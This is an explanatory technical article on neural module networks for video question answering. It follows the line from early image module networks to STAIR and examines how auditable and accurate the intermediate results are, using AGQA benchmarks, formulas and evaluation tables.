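# Auditable intermediate results in neural module networks for video question answering

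## What is a neural module network, and how does one answer a question about a video?

Video question answering is the task of correctly answering a question about a video. Some systems choose from a few candidate answers that come with the question. Others choose from one fixed list for a whole dataset, or write the answer word by word. In their survey *Video Question Answering*, Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2022) distinguish factoid questions from inference questions. Factoid questions ask for something visible, such as an object or a place. Inference questions depend on relations between events, especially time order and cause.

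"After cooking some food what did they watch?" is an inference question. It comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *STAIR*, who split it into sub-tasks: locate the clips in which people cook, move to the clips that follow, and find what the people are watching there. A neural module network has the same structure. It runs a small neural network, called a module, for each sub-task. A program fixes which modules run, in what order and with which words from the question, and a further model, the program generator, translates the question into that program. In simplified notation, a program for the cooking question reads:

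`Filter("watch", After(Localize("cooking some food")))`

Execution starts from the innermost module. Any module output before the final answer is an intermediate result, and the design is appealing because a person can inspect these results one by one.

Accuracy is no longer the main reason to build a neural module network. *CountVideoBench* (2026) describes a shift from architectures built only for video question answering to large language models that accept video as input. *An Empirical Study for Representations of Videos in Video Question Answering* (2025) reports that open models of this kind, including LLaVA-Video and Qwen2.5-VL, hold state-of-the-art results on most benchmarks. Models were still weak at time order in February 2026. *TimeBlind* (2026) tested more than 20 of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. It used pairs of videos that had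 the same static content and differed only in timing. The best model got both videos right in 48.2% of pairs, compared with 98.2% for people.

### From parsed questions to learned programs

Neural module networks began with still images. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?". A system could reuse a component that locates dogs and a component that names places. They defined five types of module, most of which output an attention map, a grid of weights that shows which regions of the image a module selects.

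| Module type | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | attention map | attend[dog] puts high weight on regions with dogs |
| re-attend | attention map | attention map | re-attend[above] shifts the weight upward |
| combine | two attention maps | attention map | combine[and] keeps the regions that both maps select |
| classify | image and attention map | label | classify[color] names the color of the selected region |
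| measure | attention map | label | measure[is] gives yes if the map selects anything |

Andreas and colleagues turned a question into a program by running an off-the-shelf grammatical parser and keeping the words closely linked to the question word. "Is there a circle next to a square?" became `is(circle, next-to(square))`. Fixed rules then assigned a module to each term. Innermost terms became attend, and middle terms became re-attend if they had one input or combine if they had two. The outermost term became measure for a yes/no question and classify for any other. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two attend modules mark the red shapes and the circles, re-attend[above] shifts the circle map upward, combine finds where the two maps overlap, and measure checks whether there is any overlap.

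Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules jointly on the final answers, without giving them correct attention maps. They expected each module to specialize, since the same attend[dog] has to work for every question that mentions a dog. On a new dataset of abstract shapes, their network beat competing approaches by as much as 25 percentage points.

Their full system also used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in sequence, to help produce the answer. The LSTM read only the question. It restored grammar that the parser had discarded (the answer to "what are flying?" should be "kites", not "kite"), and it supplied likely guesses, such as brown for the color of a bear in a poor image. Both uses are sensible, but they mean that part of the answer bypassed the modules, so someone checking the reasoning can't trace all of it through the modules' outputs.

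The parser was not designed for questions about images, and the hand-written rules that adapted it often produced no valid program. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced the parser with a learned program generator. A recurrent network reads the question and outputs module names one at a time in Reverse Polish Notation, in which every operation follows its inputs, so a flat sequence can encode a tree without brackets. For example, "What object is next to the table?" becomes find, relocate, describe. For each module, the generator also weights the words of the question, and the weighted sum of the word vectors becomes that module's text input.

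Training such a system end to end, from the final answer back to the choice of program, runs into a difficulty. A program is a discrete choice, so the usual method of adjusting parameters by small steps along a gradient cannot pass through it. Hu and colleagues minimized the expected loss

L(θ) = E<sub>l∼p(l|q;θ)</sub> [ L̃(θ, l; q, I) ],

where q is the question, I the image, l a program that the generator samples, θ all the parameters, and L̃ the loss on the final answer. The modules learned by ordinary back-propagation. The generator learned by a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a sampled program more probable when it led to a low loss. Because learning both at once from nothing is hard, they also tried a gentler start, in which the generator first imitated programs derived by rule from the dataset's own annotations and only then searched for better ones.

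Starting with imitation improved accuracy on CLEVR, a dataset of rendered images of simple objects with long, multi-step questions. Search from scratch reached 69.0% accuracy, imitation alone 78.9%, and imitation followed by search 83.7%. The older design of Andreas and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues retrained on the same rule-derived programs, reached 72.1%. In one case, the search corrected an answer by inserting an extra filter module that removed weight from the empty background before a comparison. So the program that works best is not always the one a person would have written. Hu and colleagues also note that they do not restrict what a module does during training, so its behavior can differ from what its name suggests.

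### What an attention map shows

In the network of Hu and colleagues, every module returns either an attention map or, at the top of the program, a score for each possible answer. The describe module, typical of those at the top, multiplies the image features by the map, sums the result over all positions, combines the sum with its text input and computes the scores. The map therefore determines how much each region contributes to the next computation.

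When a sub-task is to find where or when something happens, such a selection is itself the answer, and a person can check it against the video. But when the sub-task is to identify what something is, a map shows only where the module put its weight, not what it found there. Suppose that the last step of the cooking question returned a map over video frames with high weights from second 12 to second 20. A person could play those seconds, see a television, and conclude that the network had recognized it, but the map would look the same if the network had mistaken the television for a window. Wang and colleagues designed STAIR to address this problem. Its modules return results suited to their sub-tasks, such as object names, instead of always returning maps.

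### Why video needs other operations

The spatial modules of an image network can move weight up, down or sideways, but not to a later time. Zhong and colleagues warn that simply extending image techniques to video gives poor results. The cooking question illustrates why, since changing "after" to "before" may change the correct answer even though the frames and nearly all of the words stay the same.

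A video network needs modules that locate an action in time, select what comes before or after it, pick out the first or last event, and compare durations. For example, to answer "Was the person running or sitting for longer?", a system has to find when each action starts and ends, subtract the start time from the end time, and compare the two durations.

The first module networks for video appeared a few years after those for images. Le, Chen and Hoi (2021) built *VGNMN* mainly for dialogues about videos and also tested it on video question answering. Its "where" module weights the objects in each frame according to the person or thing named, and its "when" module weights the time steps according to the action. Qian and colleagues' Dynamic Spatio-Temporal Modular Network (DSTN, 2022) has several modules tailored to multi-step questions about video. Zhong and colleagues call modular designs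 flexible and transparent, but add that a network like DSTN handles only questions that break down into its predefined sub-tasks.

### AGQA: questions that come with their steps

Checking an intermediate result requires knowing the correct one, but most video datasets supply only final answers. *AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021), short for Action Genome Question Answering, is a benchmark that supplies more than final answers. It is built from scene graphs, which are annotations that list the people, objects, relations and actions in a video, with their times. The videos average about 30 seconds and come from Charades, a collection that hundreds of people filmed in their own homes.

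Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote 28 programs and 269 sentence patterns by hand, then ran the programs on the scene graphs to generate questions with their answers. For "What did they carry before putting something on a table?", the program finds the action of putting something on a table, selects the events before it, finds where the relation "carry" occurs, and returns the object. Each question therefore has a known sequence of steps, and running the program on the graph gives the correct result of each step. This produced 192 million questions on 9,600 videos. The questions were then balanced by removing some until no answer was much easier to guess than another, which left 3.9 million.

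The graphs contain errors, so a module that disagrees with one is probably, but not certainly, wrong. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had three people judge each question in a sample, the majority agreed with the benchmark's answer 86.02% of the time. They attribute the remaining errors to faulty annotations and ambiguous relations. The annotations cover only five sampled frames per action, and simple heuristics extend these labels to neighboring frames.

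Balancing the answers in AGQA proved difficult. HCRN, a conventional network without question-specific programs, scored 47.42% on the first version, and a version of HCRN that never received the video scored 47.00%. Wang and colleagues list DSTN at 49.60%. *AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) explains how a question's wording can reveal its answer. The first version had made "yes" and "no" equally common among questions about holding a dish. But a question about holding a dish *before opening the refrigerator* suggests a kitchen, which makes "yes" more likely. The revision balances the answers separately for each such time phrase, leaving 2.27 million questions. On questions about whether something exists or occurs in the video, the score of HCRN without video fell from 72.12% to 50.10%, about chance for two possible answers. Across all questions in the revision, HCRN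 scored 42.11% with video and 40.11% without it.

AGQA 2.0 also had to define "before". Suppose a person picks up a blanket, looks out of a window, and holds the blanket until the end of the video. They held the blanket before looking out of the window if one earlier frame of holding is enough, but not if the holding must finish first. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose the frame-based definition, which is reasonable, but it means the "correct" result of a temporal step depends partly on convention.

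### Three questions inside the word "interpretable"

If a network can score almost as well without the video, a right answer is weak evidence about the steps that led to it. Hu and colleagues call their network more interpretable than its rivals because people can see its reasoning procedure, and Wang and colleagues call STAIR "highly interpretable". "Interpretable" can refer to three different properties.

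A step is accurate if its intermediate result matches what is true in the video. Module-wise faithfulness means that a module performs the operation it is named for. Researchers measure it by comparing the module's results over many videos with human annotations. Causal dependence means that if someone changes the intermediate result, the final answer changes as the program specifies. Testing this requires an intervention, because comparing results with annotations cannot show it.

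A module can mark the right part of a video without detecting the activity it is supposed to find. For example, someone in a thirty-second video might cook for ten seconds, watch television for ten, and wash dishes for ten. Asked what the person does after cooking, a network marks seconds 0 to 10 as the cooking and answers "television". The marked span is accurate, but the module may mark the first third of every video because the people in its training videos usually cooked first. Testing it on a video that ends with cooking would reveal this.

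We can now extend the span by hand to second 20, so that only the dishwashing comes after it. If the network still answers "television", the answer did not depend on the span; perhaps the word "watch" was enough. Replacing the module with one that really detects cooking would not fix this, because the answer still would not depend on the span. Even a module that does what its name states might give a wrong result on this video, for example by missing the cooking because the kitchen is dim.

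## What do the modules return instead of attention maps?

In STAIR, a module that finds when something happens still returns weights over the video's frames, but a module that identifies what something is returns a vector from which a person can read a name, such as "television". Wang and colleagues submitted STAIR in January 2024, and all the results below date from then.

### Encoders, modules and classifier

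A pre-trained vision network first turns the video into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of time, and STAIR works from these vectors. AGQA supplies only eight steps per video, which Wang and colleagues considered too few for complicated questions about time. They made a finer sequence with I3D, a network trained to recognize human actions, which gives one vector for every 16 pictures at 24 pictures per second. Each step then covers two-thirds of a second, so a thirty-second video has 45 steps. They kept at most 64 steps, or about 43 seconds. In STAIR's formulas, a "frame" is one of these steps, not a single picture.

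The modules' inputs come from two encoders, both bidirectional LSTMs, which read a sequence forward and backward. The video encoder turns T frames into T vectors of length H. The text encoder produces a vector of length H for each word of the question and another for the whole question. Because the encoders read in both directions, a frame's vector can contain information about earlier or later frames. Similarly, a module that receives only the vector for "watch" may still get some information about the rest of the question.

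The model has 16 kinds of modules, each built from a few simple operations, mostly linear or convolutional layers. A program selects and connects them for each question. The output of the top module goes to a two-layer classifier, which scores every answer in a fixed list. The whole model has about 15 million parameters, and a training run took about 30 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

The modules exchange four kinds of value.

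| Value | Symbol and size | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| video feature | v, T × H | one vector for each frame |
| text feature | t, H | an action, an object, or a set of them |
| frame weights | a, T | how strongly a module selects each frame |
| switch keyword | s | a word such as "after" or "max" that selects one version of an operation |

The text feature makes names readable. It can come from words in the question, or a module can compute it from the video. Both kinds have the same form, so anyone can compare a computed feature with the vectors of known names.

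### How STAIR writes and generates a program

AGQA's own programs run on scene graphs, whereas STAIR has to answer from the video itself. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote rules that convert each AGQA program into a program for STAIR's modules. The result is a flat sequence in Reverse Polish Notation, the same format that Hu and colleagues used for images. It contains four types of token: module names, the word "video", pieces of text from the question, and switch keywords. For "After cooking some food what did they watch?", the program in nested form would be

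`Filter(Temporal(video, Localize(video, "cooking some food"), after), "watch")`

and in Reverse Polish Notation

`video  video  "cooking some food"  Localize  after  Temporal  "watch"  Filter`

This program is a reconstruction from the table in which Wang and colleagues list each module's inputs and outputs, so the original may differ in detail. The reconstruction is consistent with their module counts. Localize and Temporal each occur an average of 0.98 times per AGQA program, as one would expect if Localize usually feeds Temporal. The word "after" is a keyword that Temporal receives, rather than a separate module.

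A computer runs the sequence from left to right and keeps a stack of values. Each module takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its result back. Localize takes the phrase about cooking and the second copy of the video. Temporal takes the keyword, the output of Localize and the first copy of the video. Filter takes the word "watch" and the output of Temporal. (Wang and colleagues also refer to the top module as the first one in the program, so they may store the sequence in the opposite order. The tree is the same either way.)

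New questions don't come with programs, as AGQA's do, so a program generator has to predict them. It encodes the question with another bidirectional LSTM, and a decoder generates the program one token at a time. It is trained on AGQA's pairs of questions and programs, separately from the rest of STAIR, and predicts exactly the right program for more than 98% of AGQA questions. Wang and colleagues also tried FLAN-T5-large, a much larger pre-trained language model, but found the task easy enough for the LSTM.

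Generating the program is easy partly because AGQA's questions follow a limited set of hand-written patterns, so the generator mostly has to recognize the pattern and copy the right words into the program. The 98% result helps anyone auditing STAIR on AGQA, since the program is rarely the source of an error there. It is weaker evidence of how well the generator would handle questions that people write freely.

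### The cooking question, step by step

The earlier thirty-second video shows ten seconds each of cooking, watching television and washing dishes. With the I3D features, cooking takes up frames 1 to 15, television frames 16 to 30, and dishwashing frames 31 to 45. The formulas below come from Wang and colleagues, who leave out the activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) for brevity. Each W and b stands for numbers that the network learns.

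**Localize** finds when an action happens. It receives the video feature v and the vector t for "cooking some food":

v′ = W<sub>2</sub>(W<sub>1</sub>v + b<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub>

t′ = W<sub>3</sub>t + b<sub>3</sub>

a<sub>out</sub> = (cos(v′, t′) + 1) × 0.5

The first two lines transform the frames and the phrase so that they can be compared. The third line compares the phrase with each frame by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Ideally, frames 1 to 15 get weights near 1 and later frames get weights near 0. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so a long action can have full weight throughout.

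A frame gets a weight of 0.5 when its vector is perpendicular to the phrase's, meaning the frame is unrelated to cooking, and a weight of 0 only when the two vectors point in opposite directions. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the person is half cooking, and it may not mean that cooking is as likely as not, unless training has made the weights behave like probabilities.

**Temporal** moves from the cooking to what follows. It receives the video feature, the weights from Localize and the keyword "after":

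a<sub>out</sub> = conv<sub>s</sub>(a<sub>in</sub>)

v<sub>out</sub> = W(a<sub>out</sub> ⊙ v<sub>in</sub>) + b

conv<sub>s</sub> is a small convolutional network that computes each new weight from the old weights at neighboring positions. Each of the keywords "before", "after", "while" and "between" has its own network. For "after", it should turn high weights on frames 1 to 15 into high weights on frames 16 to 45. The second line multiplies each frame's vector by its new weight (⊙ means element-by-element multiplication), which suppresses the cooking frames, and then applies a linear layer. Temporal returns both the new weights and the new video feature.

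A symbolic executor, ordinary code that applies fixed rules to labels, would keep every frame after the cooking ends. Temporal has no such rule. Its "after" and "before" networks differ only in their learned weights, so the formula alone does not guarantee that "after" selects later frames or that "before" selects earlier ones.

**Filter** finds what the person is watching. It receives the video feature from Temporal and the vector t for "watch":

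v′ = W<sub>2</sub>(W<sub>1</sub>v + b<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub>

v<sub>agg</sub> = (W<sub>3</sub>[v′; t] + b<sub>3</sub>) ⊙ v

t<sub>out</sub> = W<sub>4</sub> sum(v<sub>agg</sub>) + b<sub>4</sub>

The square brackets join two vectors end to end. (The published second line is missing round brackets that seem to be intended.) For each frame, Filter combines the frame's content with the verb and uses the result to strengthen or weaken parts of that frame's vector. It then adds up the adjusted vectors and converts the sum into a single text feature. Frames 16 to 45 include the dishes as well as the television, so Filter has to use the verb to exclude the dishes. If it succeeds, its output should resemble the vector for "television". Filter is the top module here, so its output goes to the classifier, which produces the answer.

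Filter adds up the frames, so its output does not explicitly record when it detected the television. An auditor who wants the time has to look at the weights from Temporal, which cover twenty seconds rather than ten.

Filter also has a form that takes no verb and returns all the objects, or all the actions, in the given part of the video.

### Reading a name from Filter's output

Filter outputs a list of H numbers, which a person can't interpret directly. To interpret it, Wang and colleagues calculate a vector for each of 214 candidate answers and rank the candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors and Filter's output. The top candidate is the module's best prediction, and the top five form a short list.

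They call a step auditable if one can get the exact answer to its sub-task "with no further actions required". Comparing a vector with 214 others is arguably a further action, but a computer does it automatically, and the result doesn't need interpreting the way a map over frames does. If the network mistook the television for a window, the readout would be "window", whereas a map would look the same with or without the error. This makes the mistake easier to find, although later modules receive the vector and not the name.

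The readout always returns one of the 214 names, even if the true object is not on the list or Filter has found nothing. A low similarity might warn the reader, but a ranking alone does not show the similarities. The method also does not specify how many names to read. Filter is supposed to return every matching object, and a single vector may have to represent a phone and a tissue at once, but the ranking has no cutoff between the objects Filter found and the remaining candidates.

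### Yes/no questions and comparisons

We can turn the cooking question into a yes/no question: "Did they watch a television after cooking some food?" The first three modules stay the same, and **Exists** goes on top. It receives a vector t<sub>q</sub> for the object in question, here "television", and the vector t<sub>k</sub> from Filter:

t<sub>out</sub> = W<sub>2</sub>(W<sub>1</sub>[t<sub>q</sub>; t<sub>k</sub>; t<sub>q</sub> ⊙ t<sub>k</sub>] + b<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub>

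The module uses both vectors and their product. The product is large and positive wherever both vectors have large values of the same sign, which gives the later layers direct evidence of a match.

**Equals** judges whether two vectors mean the same thing. A program can use it to check, for example, whether the last thing a person touched was a table:

t<sub>out</sub> = W[t<sub>1</sub>; t<sub>2</sub>] + b

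This is a weighted sum of the two inputs, which cannot detect a match by itself because each vector contributes separately. The comparison has to happen in an activation function that the formula leaves out, or in the classifier that follows. The name "Equals" therefore describes what Wang and colleagues want the module to learn.

Exists and Equals both return a vector rather than a "yes" or "no". When either module is at the top of a program, the classifier translates its vector into an answer. When it is lower down, an extra layer is needed to convert the vector. Wang and colleagues add this layer when they train each module on the correct results of its sub-task.

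**Superlative** picks the longer or shorter of two actions, as in "Was the person running or sitting for longer?" It runs Localize once for each action and adds up the weights:

a′<sub>i</sub> = Localize(t<sub>i</sub>, v), for i = 1, 2

w = softmax(sum(a′<sub>1</sub>), sum(a′<sub>2</sub>)) for "max", or 1 minus that for "min"

t<sub>out</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>t<sub>2</sub>

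If Localize works perfectly, its weights add up to the number of frames the action lasts. Softmax turns the two sums into shares that add up to 1, and the output mixes the two action vectors in those proportions. Unlike the program that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give for the longest action, Superlative never computes a start or end time, so it can also handle an action that stops and resumes.

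Softmax exaggerates differences. If one action lasts a single frame longer than the other, their shares are about 73% and 27%. If it lasts ten frames longer, its share is above 99.9%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues only allow comparisons between actions whose lengths differ by more than seven seconds, or about ten frames in the I3D features. On AGQA, an accurate Localize should therefore put nearly all the weight on one action, and the readout should be a single clear name. A mixed readout would suggest that Localize had failed on at least one of the actions.

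### Most steps still do not return names

STAIR differs only partly from earlier networks. Its Localize, Temporal, ExistsFrame, Relate and XorFrame modules all return weights over frames, which are attention maps over time. The following totals sum Wang and colleagues' counts of each module in AGQA's training and validation programs.

| Main result | Modules | Uses per program |
|---|---|---|
| weights over frames | ExistsFrame, Relate, Localize, Temporal, XorFrame | 4.5 |
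| text feature | Filter, ToAction, Exists, Choose, Compare, Equals, And, Superlative, Xor | 3.8 |
| video feature | FilterFrame, AttnVideo | 2.5 |

An average program has 10.8 steps, and about 42% of them return weights over frames. This is the right kind of result for some modules. Localize has to find when an action happens, so it should return a set of frames. Relate selects the first or last span, for example to answer a question about the last thing someone touched. XorFrame returns the difference between two sets of weights, so it selects frames that belong to one set and not the other.

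The steps in the last row are harder to inspect. AttnVideo only multiplies the video by weights that are already visible, so little information is lost. More is lost with FilterFrame, which does the same job as Filter but for each frame separately, without adding the frames up. Its output can therefore contain up to 64 vectors, each of which may represent a different set of objects. Wang and colleagues found these outputs "too complex to be visualized". ExistsFrame then reduces them to one weight per frame, which can show when a person is touching something but not what it is.

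Wang and colleagues write that STAIR gives human-understandable results for almost every reasoning step. That slightly overstates it, since FilterFrame accounts for 1.3 of the 10.8 steps, or about one in eight. The main change from earlier networks is in Filter, which appears 2.2 times per program and is the module that processes the video and returns names. ToAction also returns a text feature, but it only combines a verb and an object, such as "hold" and "dish", into an action and doesn't use the video.

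Two examples from the test set show this mixture of maps and names. In the first, the program checks whether the last thing a person touched was a table. The person touches things throughout the video, so ExistsFrame gives every frame the same weight. The last two things the person touches are a phone and a tissue. Filter returns only "phone", which is not a table, so Equals still leads to the correct answer, "no". A reader can see that the intermediate result is incomplete even though the answer is right.

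The second example ends in a wrong answer. Localize correctly finds when the person is taking some clothes, and ExistsFrame correctly finds when the person is beside something. Filter then fails to recognize the object, a pillow. Wang and colleagues suggest that the video quality was too low and the person's body was hiding the pillow. With attention maps alone, a person would have seen attention on the right moment, followed by a wrong answer with no explanation. The object name that Filter returns shows where the mistake occurred. Both examples were hand-picked, so they show what a person can learn from the results when the modules work as intended, but not how often they do.

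### Questions without annotated programs

STAIR's programs come from AGQA, and most other datasets have no program annotations. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a program generator trained on AGQA 2.0 could write programs for two other datasets, STAR and MSRVTT-QA. STAR is a multiple-choice benchmark about situations in real-world videos. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues count 243,000 questions on 10,000 videos in MSRVTT-QA. These questions were generated automatically, and most are simple factoid ones.

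For this test, Wang and colleagues replaced the LSTM generator with FLAN-T5-large, which they expected to handle unfamiliar wording better. The model generated five programs per question, and STAIR used the most probable one that could run. The model produced an executable program for more than 95% of the questions, although its training data included no questions from either dataset. They dropped the remaining questions from the training and validation sets. For those in the test set, they gave the classifier random numbers in place of the modules' output.

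A program is executable if every module gets inputs it can use, even if the program splits the question into the wrong steps. For example, a program that looked for what happened before the cooking would run just as well as the correct one. The 95% therefore cannot be compared with the 98% on AGQA, which counts exact matches with the correct program.

The text inputs were less reliable too. About 15% of the text tokens in the generated programs could not be matched to words in the question by any simple rule. For these tokens, Wang and colleagues gave the module a representation of the whole question. This keeps the program running but makes the step harder to audit, because the input no longer isolates the phrase the module should have received.

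Accuracy on STAR was mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each question type. The figures for the other systems come from the creators of STAR.

| Question type | STAIR | ClipBERT | HCRN | L-GCN | CNN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 33.2 | 39.8 | 39.1 | 39.0 | 33.6 |
| Sequence | 39.2 | 43.6 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| Prediction | 38.4 | 32.3 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 31.0 |
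| Feasibility | 31.3 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 27.0 | 30.8 |

STAIR was the best system on Prediction questions, six points ahead of ClipBERT, a model pre-trained on images and text. It was the worst on Interaction questions because, according to Wang and colleagues, these are too simple to benefit from being split into steps. On Sequence questions, which are about the order of events and should suit STAIR, it narrowly beat the three systems without image-and-text pre-training but was more than four points behind ClipBERT.

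On MSRVTT-QA, STAIR scored 34.8%, compared with 35.6% for HCRN and 37.4% for ClipBERT. Wang and colleagues again attribute this to the simplicity of the questions. That is plausible, because a question such as "Who is driving a car?" needs few program steps. But the Sequence results suggest that pre-training can matter more than modular structure even for questions with several steps.

The modules are also not solely responsible for these scores. To choose among STAR's answers, Wang and colleagues joined the modules' output to the vector for the whole question and compared the result with each option. As in Andreas and colleagues' early image network, some information from the question could reach the answer without passing through any module. Wang and colleagues reported only final-answer accuracy on STAR and MSRVTT-QA, and did not measure whether Filter still returned the right names on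 those datasets.

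## How are intermediate results trained to be accurate, and how accurate are they?

On AGQA, Wang and colleagues compared the modules' results with the correct ones. They also trained the modules to return correct results, because the final answer alone gives a module little guidance. Suppose STAIR answers "dish" to the cooking question when the correct answer is "television". The mistake could lie in Localize, Temporal, Filter or the classifier, and training on the final answer alone adjusts all four in whatever way makes "television" more likely. Localize could end up marking something other than the cooking even as the answers improve. Hu and colleagues had warned of this problem in work on images, and Wang and colleagues cite the warning. To address it, they use intermediate supervision, which trains a module on the correct result of its own sub-task as well as on the final answer. Other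 researchers have also used this method in module networks for images and text.

### Where the correct results come from

Wang and colleagues obtained the correct result for each step by running AGQA's programs on its scene graphs. When they used their rules to convert an AGQA program into a STAIR program, they recorded which module each function became. They then used the value each function returned as the training target for the matching module.

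Take the question "Did they watch a television after cooking some food?" and the thirty-second video from the earlier examples. The targets would be:

| Module | Target |
|---|---|
| Localize("cooking some food") | frames 1 to 15 |
| Temporal(after) | frames 16 to 45 |
| Filter("watch") | television |
| Exists("television") | no separate target |

Exists has no separate target because it is the root (the module at the top of the program) and the final answer already trains it. In the original question, "After cooking some food what did they watch?", Filter is the root, so only Localize and Temporal have targets. Filter still benefits from the method because STAIR uses the same Filter parameters in every program, including those where Filter has a target.

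AGQA's code for computing answers from scene graphs had not been released, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own. For about 5% of the training examples, their code did not reproduce AGQA's answer, and they used no intermediate supervision on those examples. Comparing answers only catches mistakes that change the final answer. If a question asks whether the last thing a person touched was a table, and the code returns "laptop" instead of the correct "phone", the answer is still "no". Some faulty intermediate targets may therefore remain in the other 95%.

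The targets also inherit any errors in the scene graphs, and their timing is approximate. In the original annotations, "taking a pillow from somewhere" often ended after "holding a pillow" had begun. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues moved the times so that the taking ends before the holding starts. Objects and relations are labeled in only a small share of frames. *GHR-VQA* (Brilli, Pitsikalis and Maragos, 2025) reports an average of 35 annotated frames per video, out of about 900. A module that marked exactly when someone picked up a pillow could therefore disagree slightly with its target.

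### How training scores each kind of result

Localize, Temporal and ExistsFrame return frame weights. Their target y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if frame i lies between the start and end of the correct span, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues treat each weight a<sub>i</sub> as the probability that the module selects the frame, and they use binary cross-entropy as the loss. With the usual average over all T frames, this is

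L<sub>m</sub> = −(1/T) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ y<sub>i</sub> ln a<sub>i</sub> + (1 − y<sub>i</sub>) ln(1 − a<sub>i</sub>) ]

Suppose a video has four frames, the action fills the middle two, and Localize returns the weights 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The target is 0, 1, 1, 0. The frames contribute 0.22, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, about 0.16. If Localize gave every frame a weight of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. Confident mistakes increase the loss much more. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a frame inside the action contributes 2.30.

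This loss penalizes the weight of 0.5 that Localize's formula gives to unrelated frames, so training pushes those weights toward 0 and a person can read them more like probabilities.

Filter, ToAction and Superlative return vectors, which need a different loss. For each batch of training questions, Wang and colleagues collect all the names that occur in the correct results and compute a vector v<sub>i</sub> for each name with the text encoder. They then compare the module's output t with every name:

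P(i | t) = exp(t · v<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(t · v<sub>j</sub>)

P(i | t) is the probability that the output is, or contains, the object or action i. Binary cross-entropy compares each probability with 1 if i is correct and 0 if it is not.

The formula for P is a softmax, so the probabilities add up to 1. This suits a step with one correct name, but Filter often has several. If a person touches a phone and a tissue, the two names can both rank at the top of the list, but they cannot both have a probability near 1. The lowest possible loss, with 0.5 for each, is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, before any averaging over names. The network could also produce these probabilities if it detected only one object and could not distinguish between the two names. Giving each name its own independent probability would remove this ambiguity.

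The training task also differs from the readout. Training compares the correct names only with other names from the same batch of 32 questions, whereas the readout ranks all 214 candidates. The training formula uses the dot product, which depends on the lengths of the vectors, while the readout uses cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. Low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a correct name will rank first.

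Exists and Equals have yes/no targets. Ordinary cross-entropy compares the two scores from their extra output layer with the correct answer.

The total loss is

L = L<sub>CLS</sub> + η Σ<sub>m</sub> L<sub>m</sub>,

where L<sub>CLS</sub> is the loss on the final answer and the sum covers the modules below the root. Wang and colleagues set η to 1, so each step's loss counts as much as the answer's. Because they add the step losses instead of averaging them, a long program puts more total weight on its steps than a short one.

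Wang and colleagues write that they supervise every module except the root, but they define losses for only eight of the 16 kinds of module. FilterFrame and Relate, for example, have no loss of their own. By their module counts, the eight kinds make up about 6.7 of the 10.8 steps in an average program, and up to one of those 6.7 is the unsupervised root.

Researchers now apply related ideas to large language models that accept video. *Reinforcing Consistency in Video MLLMs with Structured Rewards* (2026) splits a model's caption into scene-graph facts and ordered events during training, and bases rewards on them. These facts and events are parts of a written description, so the method needs no modules. *Enhancing Video-LLM Reasoning via Agent-of-Thoughts Distillation* (2024) instead uses correct step results to evaluate candidate models, such as object detectors, by running programs step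 by step and comparing their results with the correct ones. It then trains a single video model on the resulting chains of reasoning.

### How accurate the steps are

Wang and colleagues chose to measure the accuracy of Filter, Localize and Temporal because these modules occur often and their outputs are easy to inspect. The three modules account for about 4.2 of the 10.8 steps in an average program.

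| Module and measure | Simple baseline | STAIR without intermediate supervision | STAIR with intermediate supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, recall at 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Filter, recall at 5 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Localize, overlap | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Temporal, overlap | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Supervision improved every measure. *V-STORM* (2026), a dataset for testing current video models, also scores reasoning steps separately from the answer. Models must cite times and object locations as evidence for each step, and a grounding score measures how well that evidence matches annotations.

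#### Names from Filter

Recall at 1 is the share of cases in which the top name in the readout is correct. Recall at 5 is the share in which at least one of the top five names is correct. When several objects are correct, naming one is enough, so "phone" counts as a success even if Filter missed the tissue. The baseline gives the most common names in the data for every video.

Without intermediate supervision, Filter's top name was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common name, and its top five names were less accurate than always guessing the five most common. This version of STAIR still answered 53.45% of AGQA's questions correctly, so a network can answer many questions correctly even when the names read from its steps are almost useless.

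The unsupervised Filter may detect objects despite its low recall. Training on answers alone does little to align its output with the text encoder's vectors for names, so the output may contain information about a television in a form that the classifier can use but the readout cannot. Either way, the name shown to an auditor is usually wrong.

Supervision doubled recall at 1, but the top name was still wrong about three-quarters of the time. Errors in AGQA's labels probably explain some of these cases. An auditor who reads "window" should not conclude that the network mistook the television for a window, or that this caused a wrong answer. Wrong names are so common that they must also appear on many questions that STAIR answers correctly.

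A program with several Filter steps is even harder to audit. If each top name had an independent 25% chance of being correct, both names in a program with two Filter steps would be correct only about 6% of the time. Errors on the same video are probably related, so the true figure may differ. Wang and colleagues also found that Filter is more accurate at lower levels of a program, though they give no figures for each level. An auditor therefore has more reason to trust names from those levels than from higher ones.

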